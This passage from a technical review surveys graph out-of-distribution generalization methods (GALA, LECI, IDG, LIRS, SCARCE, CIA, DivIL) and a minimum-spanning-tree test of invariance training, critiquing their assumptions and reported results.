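Chen, Bian and colleagues state that variation consistency also resolves the counterexample of Lin and colleagues, but the version with colour and shape meets both assumptions, because colour is the stronger clue in every environment of both worlds and the unstable feature varies in both. The two worlds still produce the same pooled data. An assistant fully trained on these data follows colour whenever the two clues disagree, so GALA would keep shape in both worlds, which is right in only one. The theorem behind GALA also requires that the assistant's two groups separate the variation in the *unstable* piece.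 Training data without environment labels cannot confirm this.

By the same reasoning, GALA should have kept the wrong piece in the first two rows of the table, where a fully trained assistant model would rely on the invariant piece. It did not, perhaps because the assistant model had learned both pieces only partly or because the researchers tuned the settings. A stricter test would run GALA twice on the same pooled graphs and swap the roles of the pieces for the second run, as Lin and colleagues did with colour and shape.

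### Using the environment labels that exist

In *Joint Learning of Label and Environment Causal Independence for Graph Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Gui, Liu and colleagues (2023) draw a different conclusion from the impossibility result. They argue that environment labels for graphs are easier to get than the assumptions needed to replace them. A simple program can produce many of these labels, such as the size and scaffold groups in GOOD and DrugOOD.

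LECI splits each graph into an extracted part and a remainder. It trains two additional networks, one to predict the environment from the extracted part and the other to predict the label from the remainder. The extractor learns to make both fail. Making the first network fail keeps the base out of the extracted part, because the base reveals the environment. That alone would still allow an extracted part that contained only half of the motif. Making the second network fail prevents this, because the other half would reveal the label.

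On Motif graphs with an unseen base, LECI reached 84.6% accuracy, compared with 60.9% for ERM, 64.9% for IRM and 37.8% for CIGA. With only one of its two conditions, LECI reached between 62% and 64%. IRM had the same environment labels, so the gain came from how LECI uses them. On real molecules the gains over ERM were again smaller, at 4.1 points for HIV molecules with new scaffolds and 1.3 points for new assays in DrugOOD.

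LECI assumes that the extracted part is independent of the environment, so the motifs must be equally common in all environments. If one laboratory tests more active molecules than another, LECI penalizes the use of the atoms responsible for the activity. LECI also assumes that everything outside the invariant part varies with the environment. A base that predicted the label equally well in all training environments would satisfy the first assumption, and the second would lead LECI to include it in the extracted part.

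The second condition is exact only if the remainder is unrelated to the label. When the label influences the remainder, as in Colored MNIST, LECI relies on a weaker version of the condition. In an artificial test of this case, its lead over IRM shrank to 1.1 percentage points (69.4% against 68.3%).

### Replacing environments with other assumptions

Some recent methods avoid modelling environments. In *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization*, Qiu, Zou and colleagues (2025) assume that the invariant subgraph changes less between environments than the rest of the graph. For example, a house motif keeps its shape when the base graph attached to it changes. To measure change without environment labels, they use the norm (size) of the network's internal representation. In their experiments, the norm fell when the graphs came from a new distribution,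 and it fell further as they rewired more edges at random. Their method, IDG, therefore extracts the subgraph whose representation has the largest norm. They report that it consistently outperforms earlier methods on two benchmarks.

According to a theorem in the paper, the invariant subgraph shifts less than any alternative, including one that omits part of it. This cannot be true in general for common measures of shift, such as total variation distance, because a fragment of the invariant subgraph cannot shift more than the whole. A base that stays the same throughout training can also be mistaken for the invariant part.

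MPHIL, a method by Shen and colleagues, replaces environments with *prototypes*. It represents each graph as a point on a sphere and gives each class several reference points, its prototypes. Training draws graphs towards the prototypes of their own class and pushes the prototypes of different classes apart. Much like CIGA, the method assumes that whatever the graphs of a class have in common is invariant. If a base is the most reliable sign of a class in training, this objective does not discourage the network from using it. Shen and colleagues report the best results among the compared methods on 11 data sets.

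*Learning Graph Invariance by Harnessing Spuriosity* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces LIRS, which works in the opposite order and learns the unstable features first. It starts with a self-supervised task that uses no class labels and trains each node's representation to be informative about the whole graph. Because the base is usually larger than the motif, these representations mostly capture the base. To strengthen this effect, LIRS reverses the objective for nodes that a separate network marks as important for the label. It then clusters the resulting features within each class and uses the clusters to remove these features from a network trained by ERM.

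LIRS was motivated by the concern that a model may satisfy an invariance penalty by learning only some of the invariant features. To test this, Yao, Chen and colleagues trained networks on graphs with three invariant motifs and removed two of them at test time. Predictions changed about twice as much for networks trained with IRMv1 and V-REx as for those trained with LIRS, which suggests that LIRS had learned more of the motifs.

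Instead of using environment labels, LIRS assumes that self-supervision captures the unstable features. Its marking of important nodes must also be mostly right, because errors strengthen invariant features that LIRS later removes. On Motif graphs with an unseen base, LIRS scored 75.5%, ERM 68.7% and the best competing method 73.6%. LIRS therefore leads the best competitor by 1.9 points, while the 12.51% lead given in the paper is a relative gain over a weaker method. For unseen sizes, LIRS leads the best competitor by 14.7 points. On three sets of molecules with new scaffolds, it gained between 2.9 and 6.8 points over ERM, but only 0.3 to 1.5 over the best competitor.

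*Implicit Feature Reweighting for Label-Free Graph Generalization* (Yao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) introduces SCARCE, which uses class labels only to train the final classifier. SCARCE first learns to reconstruct graphs, which forces the representation to keep both the stable and the unstable parts. A second network is trained to predict the environment from this representation, and SCARCE shrinks the directions that make the prediction possible. The final classifier has a penalty on large weights, so it relies less on the shrunken directions. The environments come from records or, where these are missing, from clusters of a self-supervised representation, and the method assumes that this division separates the unstable part. SCARCE performed best among the methods that learn without class labels in 17 of 18 DrugOOD settings.

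In the same paper, Yao, Xi and colleagues trained an ERM network on Motif graphs whose misleading correlation changed at test. Its accuracy rose from 35.4% to 73.0% during training. When they instead froze the network after ten epochs and refitted only its last layer, using data balanced so that the base graph no longer predicted the label, accuracy reached 87.5%. The network had already learned the invariant features by the tenth epoch. Ordinary training lacked information about which features to rely on, and the balanced data supplied it.

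## Graph methods that keep the wrong features

An invariance penalty can select the wrong features even when environment labels are available, whether recorded or inferred. On graphs, these penalties can keep environmental features and can also discard features needed in a new environment.

The first error can occur when a model labels single nodes in a large network, such as papers in a citation network. A node's label may depend on its neighbours, so the model has to learn how many links out from the node to include, as well as which features to use. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) show in *Dissecting the Failure of Invariant Learning on Graphs* how this requirement can make IRM and V-REx fail.

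### How far a label reaches

In their model, each node has an invariant feature and an environmental one. The vectors $X_1$ and $X_2^e$ hold these features for all nodes in environment $e$, and $Y^e$ holds the labels, which are numbers here:

$$Y^e=(\tilde A^e)^kX_1+n_1,\qquad X_2^e=(\tilde A^e)^mY^e+n_2+\epsilon^e .$$

Multiplying by the matrix $\tilde A^e$ combines each node's value with those of its neighbours. If all nodes have the same number of neighbours, this is an average. The depth $k$ is the number of steps over which $X_1$ influences a label. The labels cause the second feature, and the term $\epsilon^e$ makes this relation vary between environments. The terms $n_1$ and $n_2$ are ordinary noise.

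A simple linear graph network predicts $\theta_1(\tilde A^e)^sX_1$ plus $\theta_2$ times a similar combination of $X_2^e$, where $s$ is the depth it uses. The right solution is $s=k$, $\theta_1=1$ and $\theta_2=0$. Without a graph, the data follow $Y=X_1+n_1$ and $X_2=Y+n_2+\epsilon^e$. Wang, Wang and colleagues prove that IRMv1 and V-REx can learn to ignore $X_2$ in that case.

With a graph, suppose that the network ignores $X_2$ and sets $\theta_2=0$. Apart from the useless solution $\theta_1=0$, the gradient in environment $e$ is zero only if

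$$\theta_1=\frac{\big((\tilde A^e)^kX_1\big)^{\!\top}(\tilde A^e)^sX_1}{\lVert(\tilde A^e)^sX_1\rVert^2}.$$

This equals 1 everywhere if $s=k$. At any other depth it usually depends on the shape of the graph, so no single weight works in all environments.

For example, let each label be the average of $X_1$ over a node and its neighbours, plus noise, so that $k=1$, while the network averages twice. One training environment consists of separate triangles and the other of a single long ring, so every node has two neighbours in both. In a triangle, averaging twice gives the same result as averaging once, and the best weight is 1. On the ring, the second round mixes in values from nodes further away, and the best weight is $21/19$, or about 1.11. At this depth, the IRM condition therefore excludes every useful rule based on $X_1$ alone.

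The gradient condition does not exclude rules that also use $X_2$. Let $X_1$ and the noise in the labels have variance 1, and let $X_2$ be a node's own label plus noise whose variance is 1 in the triangles and 2 on the ring. The rule with weights 1.03 on the twice-averaged $X_1$ and 0.26 on $X_2$ satisfies the gradient condition in both environments. The V-REx penalty is zero for weights of about 1.50 and 0.23. The table gives the mean squared errors, including those on a new ring where the noise in $X_2$ has variance 20.

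| Rule | Triangles | Ring | New ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.52 | 0.68 | 3.56 |
| Zero IRMv1 penalty, averaging twice | 0.64 | 0.72 | 1.95 |
| Zero V-REx penalty, averaging twice | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1.75 |
| Invariant rule, averaging once | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The two middle rules have zero penalty and a lower training loss than the invariant rule, so they score better under IRMv1 and V-REx at any penalty weight. On the new ring, their error is lower than ERM's but higher than the 1.33 from always predicting zero. If the network could average only once, both penalties would exclude $X_2$ in this example. As with the extra solutions of linear IRM on coloured digits, a rule can have zero penalty without being invariant. A third environment would usually rule out these exact weights, but a network that can also adjust the weights of neighbours has more ways to reach zero penalty.

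Wang, Wang and colleagues give a different reason why a network may keep the wrong depth. They argue that, at certain settings, the gradient for the neighbour weights vanishes whenever the gradient for $\theta_1$ does, so gradient descent does not move the network towards the right depth. This holds for changes that only rescale a layer's output, but not in general for changes in the balance between a node and its neighbours, which are what alter the depth. Their proof therefore does not settle whether training would correct the depth, although the example shows that the objective can favour the wrong one. The theory also covers only linear networks.

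### Aligning nodes of the same class

Their remedy, *cross-environment intra-class alignment* (CIA), compares nodes instead of losses. It penalizes the distance between the representations of nodes that have the same class but come from different environments. If nodes of one class have similar invariant features and neighbourhoods in every environment, most of this distance comes from environmental features, so the network can reduce it by dropping those features. Wang, Wang and colleagues prove that CIA finds the right solution in their model under this assumption.

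The assumption matters because members of a class also differ in ways that are relevant to the label. A network can reduce the penalty by giving all nodes nearly the same representation, which removes the invariant features too. In a synthetic task with four classes and a penalty weight of 0.5, this reduced accuracy to 25%, the rate expected from guessing, after about 50 passes through the data. Aligning only direct neighbours gave 35% accuracy under concept shift after 200 passes and preserved much more of the variation in the invariant features.

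A second version, CIA-LRA, needs no environment labels. It aligns pairs of nodes that have the same class and lie within a few steps of each other, with weights proportional to

$$\frac{r^{\text{diff}}}{d\;r^{\text{same}}},$$

where $d$ is the number of steps between the nodes. The quantity $r^{\text{same}}$ is the difference in the share of neighbours that belong to the nodes' own class, and $r^{\text{diff}}$ is the total difference in the shares of the other classes. Suppose that two biology papers are two steps apart, and that 60% of one paper's neighbours and 50% of the other's are also biology papers. If the remaining neighbours are all chemistry papers for one and all physics papers for the other, the expression is $0.9/(2\times0.1)=4.5$. If they are chemistry papers for both, it is only 0.5. The method thus aligns papers most strongly when their surroundings differ in ways that it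 assumes to be environmental. It also trains a network to remove irrelevant edges.

The table shows average test accuracies on GOOD, the graph benchmark described earlier, for two networks. GAT learns how much weight to give each neighbour, while GCN uses fixed weights.

| Method | GAT, covariate | GAT, concept | GCN, covariate | GCN, concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 57.7 | 59.6 | 57.5 | 60.8 |
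| IRM | 57.6 | 59.5 | 57.1 | 60.8 |
| V-REx | 58.5 | 59.8 | 57.6 | 61.0 |
| CIA | 59.7 | 60.9 | 58.4 | 61.8 |
| CIA-LRA | 61.9 | 63.0 | 59.8 | 65.3 |

CIA-LRA beats the best competing method by 2.4 percentage points with GAT and 3.2 with GCN, averaged over the two kinds of shift. Plain CIA improves on V-REx by only about one point. CIA-LRA's lead over ERM is at most 1.4 points on Arxiv, the largest of the networks, but 12 points with GCN on the concept split of an artificial data set.

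EERM, which generates its own environments and applies V-REx to them, allowed a more direct test of the penalty. Replacing V-REx with CIA raised EERM's accuracy from 47.3% to 57.3% on one citation task and from 57.8% to 62.4% on another. CIA with the recorded environments scored higher still, at 59.5% and 65.2%, so the generated environments may also have been a weakness.

### Losing part of an invariant feature

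The opposite error is to drop environmental features and lose useful invariant ones with them. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) call this *over-invariance* in *DivIL*. Let $Z$ be an invariant feature that may consist of several parts, and let $O$ be some of those parts. Then $O$ is over-invariant if

$$\mathbb E_{\text{train}}[Y\mid O]=\mathbb E_{\text{train}}[Y\mid Z]\quad\text{but}\quad \mathbb E_{\text{test}}[Y\mid O]\neq\mathbb E_{\text{test}}[Y\mid Z].$$

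Suppose every cow in the training photographs has horns and no camel does. Horns are then enough to tell the animals apart, and the rest of the body adds no information. A classifier that learned only horns fails on a farm with a hornless breed, although body shape would still give the right answer.

This definition does not involve a penalty, and ERM can make the same mistake. Wang, Zhou and colleagues argue that invariance penalties make it more likely, because using fewer features lowers the risk of violating the constraint. They tested IRMv1 and V-REx on artificial data with eight invariant features. Each had a mean of 10 for one label and −10 for the other, with standard deviations from 0.1 to 5. To measure how much a trained network used a group of features, they set all other inputs to zero and measured the length of the resulting representation. The networks used some groups much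 less than others. However, a single feature with a standard deviation of 1 already separates the two labels almost perfectly, so any training method could underuse the rest. Without the same measurement for ERM, the test cannot show that the penalties caused the uneven use.

Their evidence from graphs consists of pictures in which they marked the edges that networks trained with CIGA relied on. In artificial graphs with a known motif, the networks often picked out only part of it. In molecules with several relevant parts, they usually concentrated on one. The pictures are selected examples, and the invariant part of a real molecule is less certain than a motif the researchers inserted. The earlier test in which Yao, Chen and colleagues removed two of three motifs is a more quantitative sign of the same problem.

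On Colored MNIST, the ERM network classified 70.7% of digits without colour correctly, compared with 69.0% for the V-REx network and 66.7% for the IRM network. IRM may therefore have learned somewhat less about the digits while learning to ignore colour, though its results varied by about two points between runs.

DivIL, the proposed remedy, adds a third term to the objective:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{pred}}+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{inv}}+\beta\,\mathcal L_{\text{contrast}} .$$

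The first two terms are the prediction loss and any invariance penalty. The third is a *contrastive* loss, which uses no labels. It compares an example with a randomly altered copy, such as the same graph with some edges missing. It is meant to make the representations of an example and its copy similar, and those of different examples dissimilar. To tell apart two graphs of the same class, a network has to keep more detail than it needs to predict the label. The method also sets part of each representation to zero when computing this loss.

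On the artificial motif graphs, DivIL raised accuracy from 65.5% to 70.0% when the misleading base appeared 60% of the time, and from 59.6% to 66.9% when it appeared 90% of the time. On six DrugOOD tasks, it improved on CIGA by 0.4 to 1.8 points. On Colored MNIST, it raised IRM's test accuracy from 65.3% to 66.4% and V-REx's from 67.1% to 67.5%. On digits without colour, it changed each method's accuracy by only 0.3 points, so it recovered little of what IRM had lost there.

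Results on a language task raise doubts about the explanation. The model was trained on image captions to decide whether one sentence follows from another, then tested on two test sets of other kinds of text. On one, every method scored between 54.4% and 55.5%. On the other, ERM scored 54.7%, IRM 55.5% and DivIL 59.2%. The contrastive loss without an invariance penalty scored 57.1%, 2.4 points above ERM, so some of DivIL's benefit comes from richer features in general and not from repairing damage done by a penalty.

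### Edits with a known effect on the answer

On most real data, nobody knows for certain whether a change to the input should change the label. Dong and Qin (2026) avoid this difficulty in *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms* by training networks to find *minimum spanning trees*. In a connected graph whose edges all have different weights, the minimum spanning tree is the set of edges that connects all vertices with the smallest total weight. An edge is outside the tree exactly when it is the heaviest edge on some cycle. The network labels each edge as inside or outside the tree.

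Take a triangle with edges $ab$ of weight 2, $bc$ of weight 7 and $ac$ of weight 9. The tree consists of $ab$ and $bc$. Dong and Qin use three kinds of edit:

1. A *bridge graft* attaches a new subgraph through a single edge. It creates no cycle that passes through an original edge, so every original label must stay the same.
2. A *two-edge attachment* connects a new subgraph at two points. Suppose that edges of weight 0.3 and 0.6 join $b$ and $c$ to two new vertices, which are joined to each other by an edge of weight 4. The new cycle contains $bc$, its heaviest edge, so $bc$ leaves the tree.
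3. An *in-base weight edit* adds nothing but makes an unused edge lighter. Lowering $ac$ from 9 to 5 brings it into the tree and pushes out $bc$.

An independent algorithm confirmed the correct answers. For the two-edge attachments, the researchers kept only cases in which an original label changed, and they proved that exactly one original label changes in each of these cases.

Each method trained a graph transformer on graphs with 16 vertices. ERM used only the original graphs. The invariance methods also used copies edited by bridge grafts. They treated these copies as extra labelled data, penalised differences between the two graphs' predictions for the original edges, or did both. Another method applied a contrastive penalty to the edge representations. Unlike the penalties in IRM and V-REx, these penalties compare each graph with its own edited copy. No method trained on an edit that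 changed the answer.

The next table gives results for 16-vertex graphs. Edits that add vertices add 16. A violation is a change in at least one original label after a bridge graft. A response is a change in the prediction for at least one edge whose correct label changed. All figures are percentages of graph pairs, averaged over three runs.

| Training | Violations | Response to two-edge attachment | Response to weight edit |
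|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 2.91 | 97.6 | 99.5 |
| Grafts as extra data | 0.94 | 76.9 | 99.6 |
| Extra data and strong penalty | 0.56 | 68.9 | 99.5 |
| Strong penalty only | 0.52 | 66.0 | 99.5 |
| Weak contrastive penalty | 2.02 | 79.0 | 99.5 |

Invariance training reduced the violations but made the network miss many more changes that mattered. Accuracy on unedited graphs barely changed. When the network had solved the original graph correctly, missing a change meant keeping an edge that no longer belonged in the tree. In each comparison on the same 1,000 attachments, the ERM network responded to 179 to 354 that the invariance-trained network missed, while the invariance-trained network responded to only 6 to 16 that the ERM network missed.

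Testing sensitivity with the weight edit alone would have hidden this cost. The share of solved graphs on which the network both ignored the bridge graft and handled the weight edit correctly rose from 97.0% for ERM to 98.9% with a strong penalty. The training seemed harmless by this measure because the weight edit adds nothing to the graph.

A likely explanation is that every attachment in training was irrelevant to the original labels, so the network could satisfy the objective by ignoring attached material. The ear tags on the cows posed the same difficulty. However, Dong and Qin did not identify the mechanism inside the network. The two-edge attachments also had lighter connecting edges than the bridge grafts and came from separately selected graphs, so we can't tell from the experiment which difference caused the loss.

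A second network, which passes messages only between neighbours, gained much less. With a moderate penalty, its violations fell from 8.3% to 7.3%, while its response to two-edge attachments fell from 82.5% to 75.1%.

### Larger graphs and a structural remedy

Networks trained on 16-vertex graphs were far less stable on graphs with 64 vertices and 64 more attached. ERM changed a protected label in 76.2% of pairs, and invariance training reduced this to 53.8–65.4%. But invariance training also reduced the response to two-edge attachments from 69.7% to 33.9–54.6% and, this time, the response to weight edits from 95.3% to 84.0–89.8%. Accuracy on unedited graphs dropped too, so the harm was visible without any special test.

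Much of the instability came from graph size. In a separate set of ERM networks, adding the new subgraph without connecting it to the old one caused almost as many violations as attaching it. A network trained on 64-vertex graphs still changed a protected label on 16% of the graphs it had solved, compared with 53% to 66% for the networks trained on small graphs.

A network can be both stable and sensitive on this task. Dong and Qin divided each graph into *blocks*, the largest pieces that stay connected when any one vertex is removed, and ran the ERM network on each block separately. A bridge graft adds blocks without changing the old ones, whereas a two-edge attachment merges old and new material into one block. On the 16-vertex graphs, violations fell from 2.91% to zero, and the responses were 98.1% for two-edge attachments and 99.5% for weight edits. The same procedure also removed the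 invariance-trained networks' violations but recovered only part of their lost response, so the remaining loss came from what they had learned.

The procedure works because the correct label of an edge depends only on its own block, a fact the researchers supplied. For tasks without such a known structure, they suggest training on both certified edits that preserve the answer and certified edits that change it. They have not tested this, and a network might still fail on answer-changing edits unlike those in its training data.
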